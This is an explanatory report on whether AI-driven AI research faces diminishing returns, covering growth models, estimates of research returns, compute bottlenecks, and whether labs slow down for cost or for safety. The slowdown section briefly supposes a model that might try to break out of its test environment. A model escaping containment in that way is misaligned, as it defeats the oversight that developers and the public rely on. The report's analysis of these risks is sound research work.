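# Is AI-driven AI research hitting diminishing returns, and are labs slowing for cost or for safety?

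## The research feedback loop and the two kinds of slowdown

AI companies now use their own AI systems to do part of the research that produces the next systems, a feedback loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of six decades of terms for this feedback, opens with Good's passage. For most of that time, mainly theorists discussed the idea, but by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, were publishing figures on how much of their own research AI does.

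Does each round of this loop produce less progress than the last? A lab, meaning a company that builds the most capable ("frontier") models, may hold one back because further training costs too much for the improvement it brings, or because the model works very well but its safeguards don't. The two delays can look the same from outside, but the first suggests that AI is getting harder to improve, and the second that it is improving faster than anyone can secure it.

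### How labs make a frontier model

Developers first gather and filter an immense number of examples, largely from the internet. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, a model learns from this data. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The developer then tests the model, releases it, and keeps monitoring and updating it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that these steps overlap in practice. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI considered sorting research tasks by training stage but decided against it, partly because tasks such as writing code for experiments occur at every stage.

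Most of the computing power ("compute") in research goes into experiments that test ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while the rest went to training that did not directly affect any public product. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and merge successful changes into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that even the big runs are experiments and that their results sometimes surprise the people who launched them.

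AI helps with some of these steps far more than others. OpenAI used Epoch's six phases of research (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) to classify the output of its agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks. In January 2026, code dominated that output. By August the agents were also doing much more technical support and monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of their output. In total, they put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

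Anthropic reports similar kinds of figures. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. They add that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It is hard to say by how much. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The extra code has also made human review a bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole.

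### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Everyone who uses the term means that models' abilities feed back into improving models, but they disagree about how strong that feedback has to be. A July note from METR (2026) sorts the definitions by that strength. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk are among those who count any feedback, while Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In a 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert requires a closed loop in which every model brings bigger gains than the one before and friction never reduces them. Lambert doubts that labs have this or will get it soon, and expects progress to look closer to linear in hindsight.

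Favaro and Clark use "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and they say this has not happened. Cunningham records that Clark has elsewhere separated this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the labs' own productivity. So a company can truthfully deny recursive self-improvement while reporting effects that Karpathy would call by that name.

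The METR note avoids the term in technical work for this reason. From here on, this report uses it broadly to mean AI systems contributing to the research that produces more capable AI systems, however strong the feedback is. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for feedback strong enough to keep speeding up AI progress with no growth in computing hardware or human researchers.

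Fully automating AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, it may not, because new ideas can get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, or because the loop can run short of an input such as data or computing for experiments. The current speed of progress doesn't show whether the feedback is self-amplifying. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), rapid progress can occur without self-amplifying feedback, and the feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates.

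### Falling returns, slowing progress, no progress

People who say AI is "hitting diminishing returns" may mean that each unit of research effort yields less than it used to, that progress is slowing, or that it has stopped. These are separate claims, but evidence of falling yields is often presented as proof of a slowdown.

A made-up lab shows the difference. It measures effort in researcher-years and progress in doublings of algorithmic efficiency, the performance each unit of computing yields. The first doubling takes 100 researcher-years and each later one takes 50% more than the one before, so the second takes 150 and the third 225. The lab doubles its effort every year until year 4, after which it can't afford further growth.

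| Year | Effort (researcher-years) | Doublings that year | Average effort per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 1.22 | 164 |
| 3 | 400 | 1.44 | 277 |
| 4 | 800 | 1.57 | 509 |
| 5 | 800 | 0.96 | 837 |
| 6 | 800 | 0.70 | 1,139 |

Returns fall in every year of the table. Progress nevertheless speeds up until year 4, because effort grows faster than the price of a doubling. In year 5 progress slows sharply, though nothing about the research has changed except the budget. And it does not stop: even in year 6 the lab gets 0.7 of a doubling. (Economists summarise how steeply returns fall with a number, r, the count of efficiency doublings that one doubling of cumulative research effort buys.)

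In this example, people supply all the research effort, so its growth depends on hiring. If AI agents do the research instead, as in recursive self-improvement, more efficient AI means more research effort from the same computers, and the effort column begins to depend on the doublings column.

Falling yields are normal in other fields. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) recounts how agriculture, drug development and computer hardware have all needed ever more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. AI labs have so far been able to add more staff and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that staff at frontier labs grew twofold to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Growth that fast could hide a steep fall in yields.

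The claim that progress is slowing fits the record less well. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. The best score on it grew almost twice as fast over a two-year period as over the two years before, and the pace changed in April 2024. This is evidence against a slowdown over those years, and stronger evidence against a halt. But we can't infer much about the feedback loop from it, because the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning.

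### Cost-driven and safety-driven slowdowns

Falling returns can slow a lab through its budget, as in year 5 of the table. When the next doubling costs more than the lab can pay or expects to earn back, the lab waits. This is a cost-driven slowdown, a delay that would disappear if computing and capital were free, with safeguards unchanged. A safety-driven slowdown would disappear if adequate safeguards were already in place, with costs unchanged.

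Both definitions classify a delay by what would have ended it, not by what the company announced. Suppose a lab has built a small version of a model and shelves the large one. If the large version would cost a billion dollars and score barely higher, free computing would end the delay and better safeguards would not. If the lab can easily afford the large version but can't tell whether it would try to break out of its test environment, the lab needs better safeguards, and free computing wouldn't help.

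Sometimes a lab delays a training run because it has not set aside the resources to build the safeguards. It may know exactly how to isolate the computers on which its agents train, but have committed the necessary engineers and machines elsewhere. If computing and capital were free, the lab could buy the work and end the delay. (Here "safeguards unchanged" means that the lab keeps the same safety standard but can spend more to meet it.) Completing the isolation would also end the delay. The delay therefore passes both tests, and there is no fact about which motive was the real one.

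A delay can also fail both tests even though cost and safety are the only obstacles. If a lab lacks both the money for a run and adequate safeguards for it, fixing only one would not let the run start. The useful question is then whether fixing both would let it start.

Plenty of delays have other causes:

- A training run can fail because the recipe was wrong. Free computing would pay for another attempt, but it would not tell anyone what to change.
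- A lab with money may find no chips to buy, or no electricity to run them. Anthropic lists chip fabrication and the expansion of power grids among the things that could hold AI back. This shades into cost, since scarce chips are also expensive chips.
- A court or regulator can forbid a run or a release. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period, which would delay even a rich and careful lab.
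- A company may simply prefer to build something else. Pachocki believes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but the company puts automated AI research and alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) first.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they might slow down for safety. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own if necessary, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns become commonplace. Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. These statements make it more plausible that a future delay would be for safety, but a company delaying for purely financial reasons could also cite safety as a respectable explanation.

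### Holding back a release, a training run or internal use

A delay's effect on the feedback loop depends on where it occurs. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. In a slower loop, better models bring in revenue, which pays for more computing.

Holding back a release mainly reduces a lab's revenue. Chan and colleagues stress that companies first use the systems that matter for automating research internally, and Anthropic's chart of its own code output marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's launch. A lab that keeps a model from the public, as Anthropic did in 2026, can therefore still use it to build the next one. Eventually, the lost revenue means the lab can buy fewer chips. Until that shortage affects its work, the lab's research may be speeding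 up even though outsiders see no new product.

Pausing a training run delays the next model and whatever the lab would have learned from the run, but existing models keep helping with research. A pause therefore lengthens the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. This "generation time" is central to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The size of the delay depends on what the lab stops. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused RL on its latest models intended for release but continued other research.

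A restriction on internal use directly reduces research effort. Researchers who are barred from giving a new model access to their code and computing clusters must do the work themselves or use an older model. Customers might not notice, because the new model could stay on sale. Such a restriction could be meant to save money just as easily as to improve safety. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

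## A growth model calibrated on recent AI progress

When AI does part of the research, progress keeps speeding up only if each improvement increases research effort by more than it increases the effort needed for the next improvement. Tadepalli (2026) models both effects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and uses data on recent AI progress to estimate which is larger. By this estimate, the two are nearly equal. The result depends mostly on how fast AI is becoming more efficient, and published estimates of that rate vary widely.

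### When AI does all the research

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, starts from a formula that the economist Charles Jones devised for technology in general. It gives the speed at which the level of AI technology, A, rises:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research output and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ (lambda), which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much progress increases with research. Doubling research doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because people or AI systems working in parallel duplicate one another's work.

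β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves its growth rate unless research output rises. Researchers can only find each idea once, and they have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Tadepalli therefore assumes from the start that returns diminish. The open question is whether research output grows fast enough to make up for it.

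If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run. Whether progress speeds up depends on r, which in this case equals λ/β. This example ignores duplication, so λ is 1. With r at 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes about 2.4 times as much research as the one before. The workforce has only doubled, so the work takes 19% longer. With r at 1.2, the next doubling takes about 1.8 times as much research, and the doubled workforce finishes it in 11% less time.

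If the first doubling takes a month, the later ones go like this:

| Doubling | Months needed, r = 0.8 | Months needed, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 1.19 | 0.89 |
| 3rd | 1.41 | 0.79 |
| 4th | 1.68 | 0.71 |
| 5th | 2.00 | 0.63 |
| 6th | 2.38 | 0.56 |
| Total | 9.66 | 4.58 |

In the right-hand column the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into just over nine months. Real systems would hit physical limits first, and r would fall below 1 as they did. Duplication makes the doubling times change more slowly in both cases. If λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 9% longer than the one before at the lower value of r, and 6% less time at the higher value.

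Returns can fall even when r is well above 1. The made-up lab in the previous section had falling returns every year because each doubling took 50% more effort than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 1.7. But if AI had supplied the effort, each doubling would have taken 25% less time than the one before. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same 50% increase to illustrate an explosion. Its example of a fizzle has the required effort triple with each doubling, so the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months.

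### Why AI has to become both more capable and more efficient

In most earlier models, research comes in interchangeable units, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much output a unit of computing yields on the tasks AI can already do. The growth model counts only inference compute, which runs finished AI models, and leaves out computing for experiments and training. Research needs a mixture of tasks, and σ (sigma) measures how far plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. At zero it can't make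 up for any of the shortage. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which means it partly can.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and enough computers to do the work of 1,000 more. Suppose also that AI can do half the tasks and never learns the rest, while its efficiency rises without limit. The automated half eventually takes almost no effort, but people still have to do the other half. Under Tadepalli's formula, the lab's output can never exceed about 5.9 times what its people could produce alone. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the tasks that don't speed up increasingly limit the whole. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would be roughly 370 times.

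Now suppose AI learns to do every task but its efficiency doesn't change. The computers still supply the work of only 1,000 researchers, spread over more tasks. Output can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers, and the lab reaches that limit as soon as AI can do half the tasks, so further capability adds nothing. Ideas keep getting harder to find while the AI workforce stays the same size, so progress slows.

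Tadepalli expresses the two requirements as ratios:

- Efficiency returns, λη/β, count how many times the supply of AI research labour doubles when cumulative research doubles once. η (eta) is the percentage by which efficiency rises when A rises by 1%.
- Capability returns, λμ/((1−σ)β), count how many times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles. μ (mu) is the percentage by which the share of human-only tasks shrinks when A rises by 1%.

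Research output can't outgrow either the supply of AI labour or the ceiling for long, so the lower of the two ratios determines the pace of progress in the long run. If that ratio is above one, each doubling of research leads to more than one further doubling, and progress keeps accelerating without new hardware or staff. If it is below one, growth fades, however high the other ratio is.

### What the calibration found

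The level of technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η, μ or β separately. But if research and technology both grow at steady rates for a while, the efficiency returns equal growth in efficiency divided by growth in research effort, both of which can be observed. Tadepalli puts these at 0.92 and 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, so efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At that ratio, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the 2 times needed to keep progress steady.

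Capability is harder to observe, because no public list shows every AI research task and whether AI can do it. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing. He then estimates how much research time lies in tasks longer than any given horizon. On the central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

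To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random sets of the six inputs:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both ratios exceed one (self-sustaining acceleration) | 49% |
| Only capability returns exceed one | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns exceed one | 7% |
| Neither exceeds one | 7% |

Tadepalli chose the ranges to span the published evidence, and different but equally defensible ranges would give a share other than 49%. The share also depends on the model being right, including its omission of limits from experiment and training compute. For both reasons, the 49% is not the probability that AI progress will take off.

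Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress accelerate, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Efficiency returns are also the lower of the two ratios in 80% of draws. In this model, the cost of running the AI researchers a lab already has is a likelier obstacle than limits on AI's range of skills, although the growth of that range attracts more attention.

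### Why measures of efficiency disagree

The 0.92 is itself an average of four estimates. The last column shows the efficiency returns that each would give on its own.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, net of cheaper hardware, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training compute for fixed language-model performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
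| Training compute for fixed image-recognition performance, 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives the price estimate half the weight because it is the only one that concerns the cost of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a lab can afford. But that estimate comes from a few open models over a short period. If all the estimates had equal weight, the efficiency returns would be 0.92 instead of 1.07, and the central estimate would switch from acceleration to slowdown. Dropping the bottom row and splitting its weight between the other two training estimates would raise the returns to about 1.24.

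That bottom row comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, for which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for about a 6,900-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more in larger training runs contributed 2,700-fold, leaving only 2.6-fold from changes that help equally at any size.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example from the same experiments. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design in a very small training run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. So an observer could record rapid efficiency gains for years while labs used one old idea at greater scale. A lab with fixed hardware could not get gains that way. But the experiments were tiny, so Gundlach and colleagues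 had to extrapolate to training runs 100,000 times larger than any they tried. Cunningham and colleagues add that labs may have found ideas suited to large scale because they were scaling up. A lab that couldn't buy more chips would have reason to look for other ideas.

Epoch AI found that even estimates of the same quantity, the yearly reduction in training compute needed for a given performance, ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Developers often don't disclose training compute, and models outgrow benchmarks too quickly for researchers to use the same one for many years. Some researchers draw a trend line through a handful of models, and one such line implied a gain of 30,000-fold a year. Others fit statistical models, which require assumptions. For example, Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, assumed in earlier work that all labs' software was equally good at any given time. A critic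 showed that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than Ho's estimate.

Better data may also account for much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. For instance, a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Most estimates also miss improvements in reinforcement learning and other late training stages, where labs have recently concentrated their effort. Allowing for these, Ho guesses that efficiency rises about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Dividing a 10-fold gain by Tadepalli's figure for research effort would give returns of about 2.7.

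Progress seems even faster when measured by price. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If efficiency gains accounted for the whole decline, the returns would be about 3, and there would be little doubt that the efficiency half of Tadepalli's condition holds.

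But prices also fall for other reasons. Chips get cheaper and sellers accept thinner profit margins, but neither lets a fixed stock of computers run more AI researchers. Developers also train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run. According to an estimate Tadepalli cites, this takes 10 to 100 times more training compute for each tenfold saving in running costs. Another study by Gundlach and colleagues, *The Price of Progress* (2025), separated out some of these causes for open models. The study attributed a fall of about 1.3-fold a year to hardware and about 3-fold to algorithms, far less than the 13-fold fall in price.

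### Earlier estimates of r

Estimates of r depend on figures for both research effort and efficiency, and either can be wrong. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for vision and language models, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort.

| Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
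| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli's efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Chess has the best data, because the ratings of chess programs record progress year by year, and it also has the lowest r. That is a reason to be cautious about the higher figures, though chess programs are a poor guide to language models.

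The language-model figure looks like the strongest evidence for acceleration, since its whole range lies above 1, but it depends heavily on counting papers. Ho and Whitfill also assembled figures for OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. Those inputs grew faster, which gives an r of about 0.96. This measure leaves out the research OpenAI builds on by people it doesn't employ. That outside effort probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so counting it would raise r.

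Forethought argues that the true value of r is higher than efficiency data alone suggest, because those data leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. Its best guess is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 once hardware stops growing. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research, r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held progress back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. With r at 0.96, progress would gradually slow instead. The present data can't rule out either outcome.

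### Testing the assumptions

Tadepalli assumes that the elasticities η and μ stay constant however advanced AI becomes. This is a strong assumption for efficiency, because a drop of about 6% in the efficiency returns would bring the central estimate down to one. Forethought expects r to fall eventually, as software approaches the best that a given computer can do, but sees no reason to think that this limit lies just above human level. For capability, the assumption has the odd consequence that AI keeps taking over a fixed proportion of the remaining human work and never finishes, so the model can't describe fully automated research.

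Tadepalli also treats quality as interchangeable with quantity within each task, so an AI that does a task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a fraction of the cost. This is reasonable for tidying up code but much less so for choosing what to research, where one good suggestion may be worth more than a thousand mediocre ones. Tadepalli rejected this kind of substitution for research as a whole, but the model still assumes it within the tasks where talent matters most. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than any person. If such AI is possible, the calibration may understate how strong the feedback could become.

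The historical data could bias Tadepalli's ratio in either direction. The ratio equals the true returns only if growth was steady. If progress was still accelerating, as METR's later examination of Anthropic suggests, the ratio is too low. But the calculation also measures research effort by counting staff, on the grounds that AI did little of the work at the time, which is no longer a safe assumption. Cunningham and colleagues note that internal coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If AI was adding effort that staff counts miss, the ratio is too high. The data also cover different periods. The staff figures start in late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

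The estimate of capability returns depends on METR's test tasks resembling real research, but these tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much of research lacks. Tadepalli also needs to know how much work lies in very long tasks, but only 15 of the tasks with measured human times take more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. Fitting the same data from one hour upwards would cut the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4, and so would assuming that no research task can substitute for another. Either change alone leaves the ratio above one, but together they bring it down to about 0.5. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each. Those ratings would be a much better basis for the estimate, but Anthropic has published only the totals.

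Jones's formula puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, which is a problem when the workforce grows very fast. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The missing limit matters more for how fast an explosion would be than for whether one begins.

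### Accelerations that fizzle out

Tadepalli's condition describes where the feedback leads as AI keeps improving. To assess how strong the feedback is now, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the return to research, the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from greater efficiency. If the product exceeds one, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

They set the return to research at 1, close to Tadepalli's figure. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15%.

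The evidence so far suggests an average productivity gain of about 9% per point. Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers. By the time its models had gained 16 points, staff were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, which would put the true average even further below the threshold. But the recent rate could be higher than the average. If productivity had doubled over the last four of those points, the recent rate would be about 19% per point, already past the threshold. Chan and colleagues accept that the threshold lies ahead, and think newer systems are probably approaching it.

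Crossing it would not guarantee a lasting acceleration, because AI may speed up only part of the work. Imagine a training run whose cost divides equally between a process that AI can improve and one that it can't. Making the first process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it free cuts the total by only 50%. Progress would surge at first and then stall at a twofold gain, unless AI learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because a method can't be improved much further. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, researchers can at most double its efficiency.

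They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new model designs. AI could therefore get rapidly better at improving algorithms while its usefulness elsewhere in the economy rises at the old pace.

Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a similar conclusion using a different model. Burtsev divides the research gain from better AI by the rate at which research gets harder. While this ratio is above one, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. As researchers exhaust an approach, the ratio falls below one and the amplification stops until a new approach offers more room for improvement. Burtsev also shows that labs that learn from one another can cross the threshold together even if none would alone. Estimates based on a single company, such as the 9% for Anthropic,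 could miss this effect.

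## Whether computing power is the limit

Tadepalli's model includes the computers that run AI researchers but leaves out the ones those researchers would need for experiments. A lab with a million AI researchers and too few chips to test their ideas might not progress much faster than it does now. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to self-sustaining acceleration, although its author isn't convinced by it. The published evidence is mixed, and much of the disagreement is about whether experiments have to get bigger as models do.

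### Why AI researchers could run short of experiments

AI research takes both thinking and experiments. Someone can propose a change to a training method in an afternoon, but nobody knows whether it works until they have trained a model with it.

Like OpenAI, some other labs use most of their research compute on experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a minority of research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending as they prepared to go public. AI systems that do research also need chips, so a lab that can't buy more has to take some away from experiments whenever it adds AI researchers.

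The argument that computing power is the limit assumes that thinking and experiments are complements, meaning that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. Sceptics argue that better researchers choose better ideas and design tests that need less computing power, so they learn more from the same chips. People who accept the premise think that ideas eventually need a large test, however clever the researcher is.

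Here σ, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily a lab can substitute between research labour and experiment compute, rather than between research tasks. If σ is zero, the lab needs the two in fixed proportions. If it is below 1, adding labour alone can raise output only up to a limit. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. The table shows research output when a lab adds researchers but no experiment compute, assuming the two inputs start with equal weight.

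| Researchers | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as many | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times as many | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 times as many | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 330 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for a lab whose AI can do everything its human researchers do. When σ is above 1, the condition is still that r exceeds 1. When σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, because labour is only part of research effort. If labour's weight is two-thirds, roughly what Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, r must exceed about 1.5.

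When σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough to make progress explode. An explosion would happen only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced, and in that case human researchers could have caused one without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. So if labour and compute are complements, the estimates of r in the previous section don't settle whether AI progress can explode on fixed hardware.

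### What labs' spending suggests

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They assembled 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from the data company PitchBook and based compute prices on the cost of renting chips. They took wages from company accounts where they could and otherwise pieced them together from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

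If labour and compute substitute easily for each other, labs should use much more compute per employee when its price falls. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, at 2.58. At that value, each time the price of compute halves relative to wages, a lab uses about six times as much compute per employee.

They then counted how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest model. This may be the useful quantity, because a test that was informative for GPT-2 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. On this measure their estimate of σ was −0.10. In the theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

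Both results come from the same decade, in which wages became a smaller share of what labs spent on research. Compute was getting cheaper, and buyers who spend a growing share of their budget on something as its price falls are probably using it in place of something else. But the largest models grew so fast that a frontier-size experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Labs spent a growing share on those experiments anyway, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

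Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods:

| Data used | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate in the bottom row, 0.89, is below the threshold of 1. The gap is only about one standard error, too small to show that labour and compute are complements, but it means the case for easy substitution depends on how one prices a chip.

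The estimates in the right-hand column are less reliable than they look. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Using the wrong fraction would not matter if the true fraction stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. They warn that the estimate for frontier-size experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption holds the number of such experiments constant for the whole decade. The assumption also puts the same training-compute figures on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits the data almost perfectly.

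Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They would like labs to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. That would be expensive, but AI agents could stand in for some of the human labour. The cheapest alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers thought doubling researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, this would be evidence that compute is the bottleneck.

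### Whether small experiments are enough

Chan and colleagues think the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. They don't know whether experiments need that. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and more research might improve those predictions. But an idea that works better at scale can look much less useful in a small test than it really is. The transformer worked better at scale in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

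Labs can already learn from small experiments, but this doesn't remove the bottleneck. Suppose a lab learns all it needs from experiments a thousandth the size of its largest run. It can then run a thousand times as many on the same compute, but if the largest run grows tenfold, each experiment must too. In Whitfill and Wu's model, such a fixed advantage changes neither their estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, so that the smallest useful experiment kept shrinking relative to the largest run.

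More efficient algorithms don't automatically help either. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also make the main training run more powerful by the same proportion, and the experiments then have to match that more powerful run. Chan and colleagues still list lower-compute experiments among the possible ways around the bottleneck, along with research methods that rely less on compute and improvements that need no experiments. Some code optimisations need no experiments because a programmer can sometimes show, without training a model, that a faster version gives the same answer.

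Even unlimited experiments might not keep models improving if the main training run can't grow. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which training compute limits how much better algorithms can help. If that compute stays at 10 units, improving the algorithms from level 1 to level 10 makes the model ten times as capable, but going from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Real algorithms are unlikely to behave so neatly, but a lab with fixed hardware could find many ideas that it lacks the compute to use.

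Cunningham and Whitfill write in a note for METR that they don't find the evidence for any proposed bottleneck overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR later examined Anthropic and also found no clear bottleneck. But Anthropic kept buying more compute, so its experience doesn't show what would happen on fixed hardware.

### How fast compute is growing

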